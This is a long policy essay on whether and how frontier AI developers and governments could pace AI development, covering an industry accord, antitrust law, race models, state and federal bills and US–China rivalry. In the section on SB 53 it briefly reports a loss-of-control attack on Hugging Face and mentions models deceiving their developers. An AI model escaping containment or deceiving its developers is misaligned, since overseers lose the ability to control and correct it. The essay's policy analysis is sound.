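According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing, so each company can choose its own. The auditors report to the company's board, and the company doesn't have to publish what they find. Rivals may therefore never learn that a company has failed an audit, so the accord gives them little new reason to trust one another. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could make their audits easier to compare. They also accepted that it might make sense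 to turn the four layers into law over time.

Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme in the 1980s. A study published in 2000 found that its members were reducing pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident, has a better reputation. Its inspection teams visit every plant and include staff from other companies' plants, much as Musk suggests for AI.

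Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to government backing. The nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor its work and punish offenders, and Responsible Care had no such support. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the same point about the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, who can change what a bank does because the government can impose serious penalties on it.

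The clearest progress since the accord has been in the outside evaluation of Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord deserves limited credit for this, because more than two weeks before signing it, both companies had already promised to admit evaluators.

Anthropic has also taken steps that the accord doesn't require. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that it postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve alignment and better protect its model weights. Anthropic says it will wait longer if its safeguards are inadequate in January. Smaller research projects continue. The company has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

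It is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research intended to make the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe to use internally. So even a company whose share prospectus suggested otherwise will give up some speed without an agreement. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, so the company would apparently give up more speed if its rivals had to do the same.

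### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that breaks it can be fined $100 million or more, and its managers can go to prison. Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, meaning that they don't consider any benefits. These include price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to pace AI development as purely a restriction on output, and so illegal per se, because the companies would be agreeing to supply less, or to supply later, than they would if they competed.

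An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is bad for the public. A court might be more willing to accept a narrow agreement about dangerous training runs, but few companies would want to risk a lawsuit.

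The law firm Holland & Knight thinks companies face much less legal risk when they invest together in safety research but set their own timetables than when they promise to slow down together. But joint research still leaves each company free to race.

Existing exemptions have a similar gap. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge companies that register a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and people who sue them can recover only their actual losses. The act doesn't generally protect an agreement that restricts members' research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity reassures companies that share technical warnings, but does not necessarily cover agreements about pace or release dates.

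Companies could once consult guidelines from 2000 on agreements between competitors. Under those guidelines, a research venture was presumed lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could compete closely with it. Agreements between companies that together held less than 20% of the market were also unlikely to cause concern. A pact that covered every leading developer would probably fail both tests. The government withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) supports restoring them.

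AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. What this would change depends on who grants it:

| Form of protection | What it would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Justice Department review of a specific plan** | The companies learn whether the department currently intends to sue | States and private parties could still sue, and the department could change its mind |
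| **New federal guidelines** | Companies know how both antitrust agencies would judge an agreement | Courts would not have to follow the guidelines |
| **Exemption by Congress** | A pact within its terms would be legal under federal antitrust law | State and foreign law, unless Congress overrides state law too |

An exemption from Congress would not protect the companies in Europe, where EU competition rules specifically forbid agreements that limit technical development unless the benefits meet strict conditions. The exemption would remove one reason not to slow down, but the companies would still have to agree on a pace and check that everyone kept to it.

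Officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited worried companies to a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who once held the same post, said that legitimate collaboration on safety was already legal.

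The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that companies have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. This claim is convincing for shared tests and warnings, but much less so for an agreement to delay training, which is the part of Amodei's plan that needs a rival's consent. Companies can still lobby together for a law that would slow them all, because American antitrust law protects joint appeals to government.

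### The cartel objection

Some critics think antitrust law should block Amodei's plan because they regard it as a cartel. If the leading developers slowed down together, they could spend less on training, sell their current models for longer and worry less about being overtaken. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

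Il Foglio sees a classic attempt to raise rivals' costs in Anthropic's decision to accept embedded evaluators and then ask governments to impose them on everybody else, including companies that can less easily afford them. The newspaper compares this with the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which both groups support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. It thinks Anthropic has both motives. aicentral raises the related worry that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market.

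Competitors have abused technical agreements before. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Competition might have produced cleaner cars. AI companies that agree on a common safety standard could likewise settle on a low one.

The main reply is that competition doesn't always serve the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war hurts companies but benefits their customers, so the law is right to stop companies from agreeing to end it. When competition leads companies to pollute, the public is harmed too, and an agreement to pollute less is very different from price fixing. If the danger from AI is real, a race in which companies neglect safety is more like pollution than a price war.

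Fudenberg and Koh's model can separate the two motives. In their example, profits rise by about 22% if both firms gain one unit of capability. Firms like these lose money by slowing down together, so they would do it only to avoid a disaster. But if a firm's profits depended more on its rival's capability (β = 0.6) than on its own (α still 0.5), profits would fall by about 10% when both firms advanced. The firms would then want to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe.

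It isn't obvious which case describes the real industry. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in a single quarter while its rivals were also releasing stronger models, which suggests that joint progress enlarges the market. But Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter, partly because it spent so much on computing power, so some developers might well earn more if all of them trained less.

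Slowing down is also a poor way to protect a lead if newcomers don't have to join, because they would catch up while the leaders waited. The cartel objection is therefore strongest when companies ask for both an exemption and rules that bind newcomers, the combination that the trade commission's chairman criticised. But Amodei's main reason for wanting such rules, as quoted in The American Conservative, is that they cover companies unwilling to cooperate. A pact may not hold without these rules, although they do give the leaders some protection.

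Careful drafting could reduce the protection a pact gives the leading companies. The limits could apply only to the largest training runs and expire after a fixed time unless a public body renewed them. The companies could agree not to discuss prices or customers, and an outside body could set the safety standard. These terms would not completely remove the leaders' advantage. Whether the remaining advantage is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely a disaster is without the pact, and the two sides disagree about that likelihood.

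### Sharing the gains

Even if a slowdown prevented every accident, a few companies could still get most of the benefits of AI, which was the other pitfall that participants in the Tokyo workshop named. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the Windfall Clause as a remedy. A company that signs it promises to give away a large part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily high compared with the world's economic output.

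Suppose the clause covers 20% of annual profits above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company would give nothing until its annual profits passed $1.2 trillion. If it made $2 trillion, it would give away 20% of the remaining $800 billion, or $160 billion. Signing today has a low expected cost because any one company is unlikely to make such profits. It would be much harder to get the same promise from a company that had already won the race.

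The clause could also make the race a little less intense. In the original example, releasing alone was worth 70 to a company and testing alone was worth 10. If the company that released alone had to give 25 to the public, it would keep 45. Trust could then be enough to make both companies test, as in the example at the start of this section. If it had to give the 25 to its rival instead, the rival would have 35 rather than 10, and each company would do better by testing, whatever the other did. But competitors sharing profits would look even more like a cartel than if they only slowed down together.

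A real windfall clause would have a weaker effect, because it would leave the winner with most of its profits. It would also have to remain effective until the profits arrive. A company could move profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, or its shareholders could demand a change. OpenAI's history is discouraging. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. It removed the limit when it restructured in October 2025, after its value had risen enormously.

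The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company in exchange, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. It can therefore start giving money away much sooner than under the old limit, but it will probably receive a smaller share of any extraordinary profits.

At Anthropic, the promises come mostly from individuals. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had promised to match their donations.

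These gifts could be very large, but their size depends on the value of the companies' shares, so the donors and the causes they support gain if the companies keep growing quickly. The donors also choose who receives the money. People in a country without a frontier developer may benefit, but they have no right to any of the money and no vote on how it is spent.

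## Legislatures, regulators and courts

Legislatures can bind every developer that does business in their territory, including companies that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement or would leave it when a rival pulled ahead. Regulators and courts can punish developers that disobey. Public bodies can also permit cooperation, for example by exempting an agreement on the pace of AI development from antitrust law.

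In Gan's three-lab example, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe far more than one lab's restraint does. A penalty for racing also protects careful companies, because rivals gain less by taking advantage of their caution.

Legislatures are slow, however. On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on developers to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They said AI would probably advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Nine days later, Amodei gave much the same reason for companies to set standards voluntarily, but added that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

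### What governments want from AI

Governments have reasons to want fast AI development, including tax revenue and military advantage. President Trump sees AI as critical for global competition and the American stock market, and has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

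Officials can also become attached to particular companies. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia on 12 November 2026. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Elections pull politicians in both directions, because many voters want stricter rules while some of the largest donors want lighter ones.

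Legislators also depend on developers for expertise. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a detailed framework for regulating frontier AI that Anthropic published in June 2026, including the levels of computing power, revenue and research spending that would trigger the rules. A legislature with few technical staff may find such a draft hard to improve on, although the developer that wrote it has an interest in which competitors it covers. Government testing institutes reduce this dependence, but they rely on developers for access to models.

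### When regulation helps

A well-meaning regulator can intervene in the wrong conditions. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model developers who race through a series of stages toward a prize. A developer that ignores safety works s times as fast as a safe one, but runs a risk, p, of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

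Suppose the prize is near and worth far more than any sales along the way, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, and we can call each one's payoff for its time 1. Two unsafe developers would get 1.5 each if nothing went wrong, because they finish sooner. An unsafe developer with a safe rival would get 3, because it takes the whole prize. If the risk of a setback is 60%, these two payoffs fall to 0.6 and 1.2:

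| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Both developers would prefer a race in which everyone acts safely, but each does better by acting unsafely, so both do, and their payoffs are 0.6. A regulator that made both act safely would raise their payoffs to 1.

In general, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads without regulation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer can win the whole prize from a safe rival as well as share it with an unsafe one. With s at 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%:

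| Risk of a setback | Best for developers together | What they do without regulation | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Ignoring safety | Ignore safety | Wastes benefits |
| **33% to 78%** | Safety | Ignore safety | Makes them better off |
| **Above 78%** | Safety | Act safely | Changes little |

Regulation helps in a wider range of conditions when there are more developers, because an unsafe one is more likely to win the race.

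The advice changes if the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about sales at each stage. Suppose those sales are worth 4, safety costs 1, and a regulator catches each unsafe developer half the time and takes away its sales for that stage. Two safe developers get 1 each, while two unsafe ones would get 1.2 each at a 20% risk of a setback. But neither safe developer will switch first, because an unsafe developer with a safe rival gets only 0.96. The regulator therefore makes developers too cautious, and they would earn more if it watched them less closely.

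Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They get similar results for a near prize when a setback also hurts the other competitors, but they don't count harm to the public. In the example with a near prize, ignoring safety is better for the developers at a risk of 20%, but it would be worse overall if each setback also harmed the public by as much as a safe developer wins.

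In 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 25%. Read literally, the table implies that a government should not enforce safety at that level of risk. That would be reasonable if a disaster ruined only the company responsible, but not if it ruined everybody. The model is more useful for deciding how strictly to regulate AI products whose failures hurt mainly their makers.

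### Penalties and rewards

Han and colleagues later compared penalties with rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). In their model, a safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

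Penalties work over a wider range of conditions. They can reduce unsafe behaviour even if the developer that imposes them loses as much speed as its rival. If they are strong enough to stop both developers, they favour safety throughout the range from 33% to 78%. But very efficient penalties also discourage risk-taking below 33%, where it benefits the developers. A public agency could easily cause this problem, because it doesn't have to slow its own research to punish a developer.

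Rewards for safe rivals help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, if a reward increases a safe rival's speed by 1.5 and reduces the giver's by 0.5, the giver can displace unsafe developers when the risk is above 56%, rather than 78%. Safe developers who accept rewards without giving any do even better, so few developers keep giving them. A government could solve this by paying for the rewards itself.

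Rewarding safe developers didn't discourage useful risk-taking in Han and colleagues' simulations, so they recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and stronger penalties when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft. But their model treats a safe developer as harmless at any speed, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model speed itself creates the danger once capability passes the safety threshold. In that case, a government that gave careful frontier developers extra computing power could make the race more dangerous, and money for safety research would be a better reward.

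### Unequal developers

Both papers treat developers as equals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour is less common in these networks, so there is less need for regulation.

The best-connected developers also influence the rest. When the prize is near, forcing a few of them to be safe greatly reduces unsafe behaviour among the others. When it is distant, forcing only the best-connected developer to be safe usually makes all the developers safe, even when some risk-taking would have been useful.

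These results support laws that cover only the largest developers, but the results depend on smaller developers copying a successful leader. The effect of unequal connections nearly disappears if well-connected developers don't earn more from their extra contests. The frontier race also has only a handful of leading companies, several of them close in capability. If one had to be careful and lost customers as a result, its rivals would have little reason to copy it.

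### Taxes and public procurement

A government can also change what a race is worth. In Naudé and Dimitri's *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), teams compete for a prize of 1. A team with no active rival wins with probability ax/(b + x), where x is the amount of research, a is the best chance its technology allows and b reflects the difficulty of the research. Each unit of research costs c. A team that cares most about winning does research until it expects only to break even, at x = a/c − b.

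If a is 0.8, b is 0.4 and c is 0.5, the team does 1.2 units of research and has a 60% chance of building AGI. Weaker teams stay out because they would expect to lose money. Now suppose the government announces a tax on the winner, with a higher rate for more dangerous AGI. If the team expects a 50% tax, it does only 0.4 units of research and its chance falls to 40%. If it expects a 75% tax, it gives up.

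Such a tax would discourage a reckless team only if the team expected the government to judge its system harshly. Developers tend to trust their own precautions, so many would expect a low rate. The government also couldn't collect anything after a disaster that killed everyone.

Naudé and Dimitri also recommend public procurement. A government would buy AI that falls short of AGI, but only if developers built in particular safety features. The government could also bring companies together in one project, which would make it harder for a private monopoly to keep the benefits.

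However, a second prize also pays for more research. If it adds 0.1 to a in the example, the team does 1.4 units of research and its chance of building AGI rises to 62%. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that this makes public control more urgent. They also expect the extra research to improve quality, but in their equations more research does not make an AGI safer. Procurement therefore helps only if the benefit of its safety conditions outweighs the harm from the extra research it funds.

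### The rules in force

Existing laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure and fines. California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws whose sponsors issued the September statement. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026.

| | Developers covered | Main duties | Enforcement |
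|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Describe new models; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; the largest also publish and follow a safety framework | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Mainly those with similar models and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
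| **EU AI Act** | Those that offer general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties generally above 10²⁵ calculations | Document models; for the most powerful, also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | European Commission; can evaluate models, restrict sales and fine up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The third state law is Illinois' SB 315. Anthropic supported it, as it did the other two, when the company was asking mainly for transparency.

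None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. SB 53 does make one kind of voluntary promise harder to break, because the attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework, but the developer writes that framework itself. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies could satisfy such requirements without being candid.

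The fines differ greatly in size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The largest EU fine on a company with a full year of revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. California's $1 million penalty is therefore unlikely to change a decision about a major model, though the publicity from a lawsuit might.

Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that seriously increases the risk of catastrophe.

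The same attack may soon test the EU's powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed attacks of this kind. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, had reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

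Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can control which models reach European customers but has much less power over a dangerous model that a company uses only in its own laboratories. That would be a serious gap, because recursive self-improvement could happen mostly inside a company.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill would give the US government some power over unreleased models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It places more duties on larger developers, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

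| Developer | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| **Large** | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
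| **Very large** | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation that can inspect unredacted records at any time |

If the verification organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

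A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million a day for each violation. That is only about 5% of what Anthropic earned each day in the third quarter, so the threat of criminal charges for deliberate violations would probably matter more.

These powers are better suited to a specific emergency than to a race. A developer that moves quickly but shows no sign of imminent catastrophe would face no order. The standard for ordinary precautions is also loose, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects AI to cure most diseases could use that expectation to justify large risks.

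### What Congress could pass

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it had not become law by early December. Trahan was rewriting the bill, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to the rewrite. Politico reported that the new version would require companies to report more safety incidents, and to disclose and audit their use of AI to build more capable AI. Bills expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

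The midterm elections improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would still need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes interest from both parties in frontier safety rules, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

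Some Republicans have already joined the effort. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan group of House members, plans to help write AI bills. The July incidents also gave supporters of regulation a concrete argument. The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer cited them in August when he called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), published by his office.

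A much stricter proposal would treat AI companies somewhat like national banks. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative, wants every AI company to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both.

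The threat of losing a charter would deter a large developer more than a fine. But requiring approval from Congress would make the largest companies' future depend on party politics and give them even more reason to spend money on elections. By late November, Jayapal had released only an outline, which doesn't define an AI company.

### The preemption dispute

Much of the argument in Washington is about preemption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

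Trahan's revision, announced on 19 November, would replace this ceiling with a floor. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective, which could be difficult if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal law did.

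The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. His association estimates that preempting those rules would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

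The argument about small companies is reasonable for rules on everyday AI products but weak for frontier safety laws, which place most of their duties on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. These companies can afford to file similar reports in three states.

State lawmakers reply that Congress moves too slowly to be the only legislature that can act. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would have frozen some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia said at a debate (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Fiefia still thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

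To reduce the risks of an AI race, the strength of a common rule matters more than whether a state or the federal government makes it. California can regulate developers based elsewhere if they do business in the state, so its law already affects most leading American companies. A weak federal law that barred states from setting stricter rules would remove that constraint from all of them at once, while a strong federal law could reach companies that avoid the strictest states.

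### The administration's case

The Trump administration argues that differing state AI laws burden companies and threaten American leadership in AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Five months later, Trump tried to weaken the laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

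In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. Courts may have to settle the question, but legal pressure can lead states to change their laws before a ruling. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided.

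Political pressure worked faster in Utah. Fiefia had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee unanimously, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia, who defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, plans to reintroduce it.

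The administration accepts some oversight. Trump signed the voluntary White House accord in September, and under an earlier order the administration asked some companies to let the government examine frontier models for 30 days before release, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. A company can refuse such a request, so a cautious rival gets little reassurance from it.

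The administration's concern about China is its strongest argument against rules that limit the speed of AI development, because an American law can't slow a Chinese developer working in China. That concern is a much weaker argument against requiring audits and incident reports, which need not delay research much.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei agrees that the United States must stay ahead of China, but thinks it has time for stronger rules. Anthropic had asked mainly for transparency until June 2026, when it called for mandatory testing and for an agency that could block dangerous models. Amodei compared this with the government's approval of aircraft. His essay of 30 November goes further, and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The following table compares his five principles, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News describe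 them, with the FRONTIER Act as introduced:

| Amodei's principle | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|
| **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release | Published reports before release; large developers also report catastrophic risks from internal use |
| **Testing and audits** by the government or licensed testers, with power to block training, internal use or release | Yearly audits; power to block models only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
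| **Embedded evaluators** with employee-like access | A licensed verifier with access to records, for the largest developers |
| **A speed limit** of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one | None |
| **Pacing**, through power to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety | None, apart from emergency orders |

The last two would affect a race most directly. The waiting period would give human researchers time to study a model before it helps to build its successor, and the agency in charge could extend that period. Companies could still use the model for safety work during the wait. Because every frontier developer would have to wait, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

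To pace AI development, Amodei prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities over limits on computing power. Capability thresholds would remain relevant as training becomes more efficient, but capabilities are harder to measure than computing power, and a company could understate what its model can do. Amodei proposes no specific thresholds and would leave them to an expert agency, whose choice would largely determine how much the law slowed development.

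Amodei wants federal law to act mainly as a floor. He also wants to keep existing liability, so a company that followed the rules could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that the reports and audits would be strict enough, because companies already test their models and it is unclear who would decide whether a test was good enough.

### The Pentagon dispute

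A government can also use its power over AI developers against a company that limits how its AI is used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

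Courts have disagreed about the supply chain risk designations of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

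The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning could discourage precautions at other companies, because many safety measures depend on a developer having some influence over its model, such as the ability to correct it, monitor it or stop it from doing certain tasks. The military also has a real concern, since it can't easily rely on a system that a supplier might restrict during a war.

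The dispute was about what a customer could do with Claude, so it is only indirect evidence of how a government would treat a company that slowed its research. But it makes any restraint that officials dislike riskier for a company. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the designation lowers the payoff from cooperating alone, and a rival that accepts every military use can take the business that Anthropic loses. The California ruling offers some protection, but it came about six months after the dispute began, which is a long delay in a fast race.

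## Rival states and international bodies

No American law binds a Chinese developer working in China, so a slowdown that covers every frontier developer would need the consent of at least two governments. A court can enforce a contract between two companies, but no court or police force can make the United States and China keep an agreement, so it would last only as long as both preferred to keep it. The UN Security Council can order states to act, but either country can veto its decisions.

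A company that comes second in the race loses sales, while a government that comes second may fear that its rival will disable its weapons or dictate terms to it. This fear adds to the enmity between the two sides. Military programmes are also secret, so a government may take a long time to notice that its rival has sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long enough delay in noticing makes pacing impossible to sustain.

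States have some advantages over companies. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, and an agreement between two parties is easier to keep than one between many. Each government can impose rules on every developer in its territory, and both have satellites and spies to monitor the other.

### What the two governments want

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", the US government argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. The plan calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of chip export controls.

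In 2017, China's State Council said it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI+ plan of August 2025 is mostly about using the technology. The plan's targets include adoption rates for AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House of Representatives committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost many industries and are not aiming for AGI.

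If Chan is right, American officials are racing toward AGI, a goal the Chinese government has not adopted, though published plans are weak evidence of what a government does in secret. The Chinese government could still adopt that goal quickly if one of the Chinese companies pursuing AGI came close to building it.

### Whether slowing down hands over the lead

The usual argument against an American slowdown is that China would carry on, catch up and then take the lead, leaving the world with the same dangers and a worse leader. The argument depends on how far behind China is and how fast it could advance after catching up.

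China is far behind the United States in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

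Older national figures also suggest a large gap between the two countries, which a comparison of two sites can't establish. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter export controls, put Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese customers wanted an estimated 1.8 million of a single Nvidia model.

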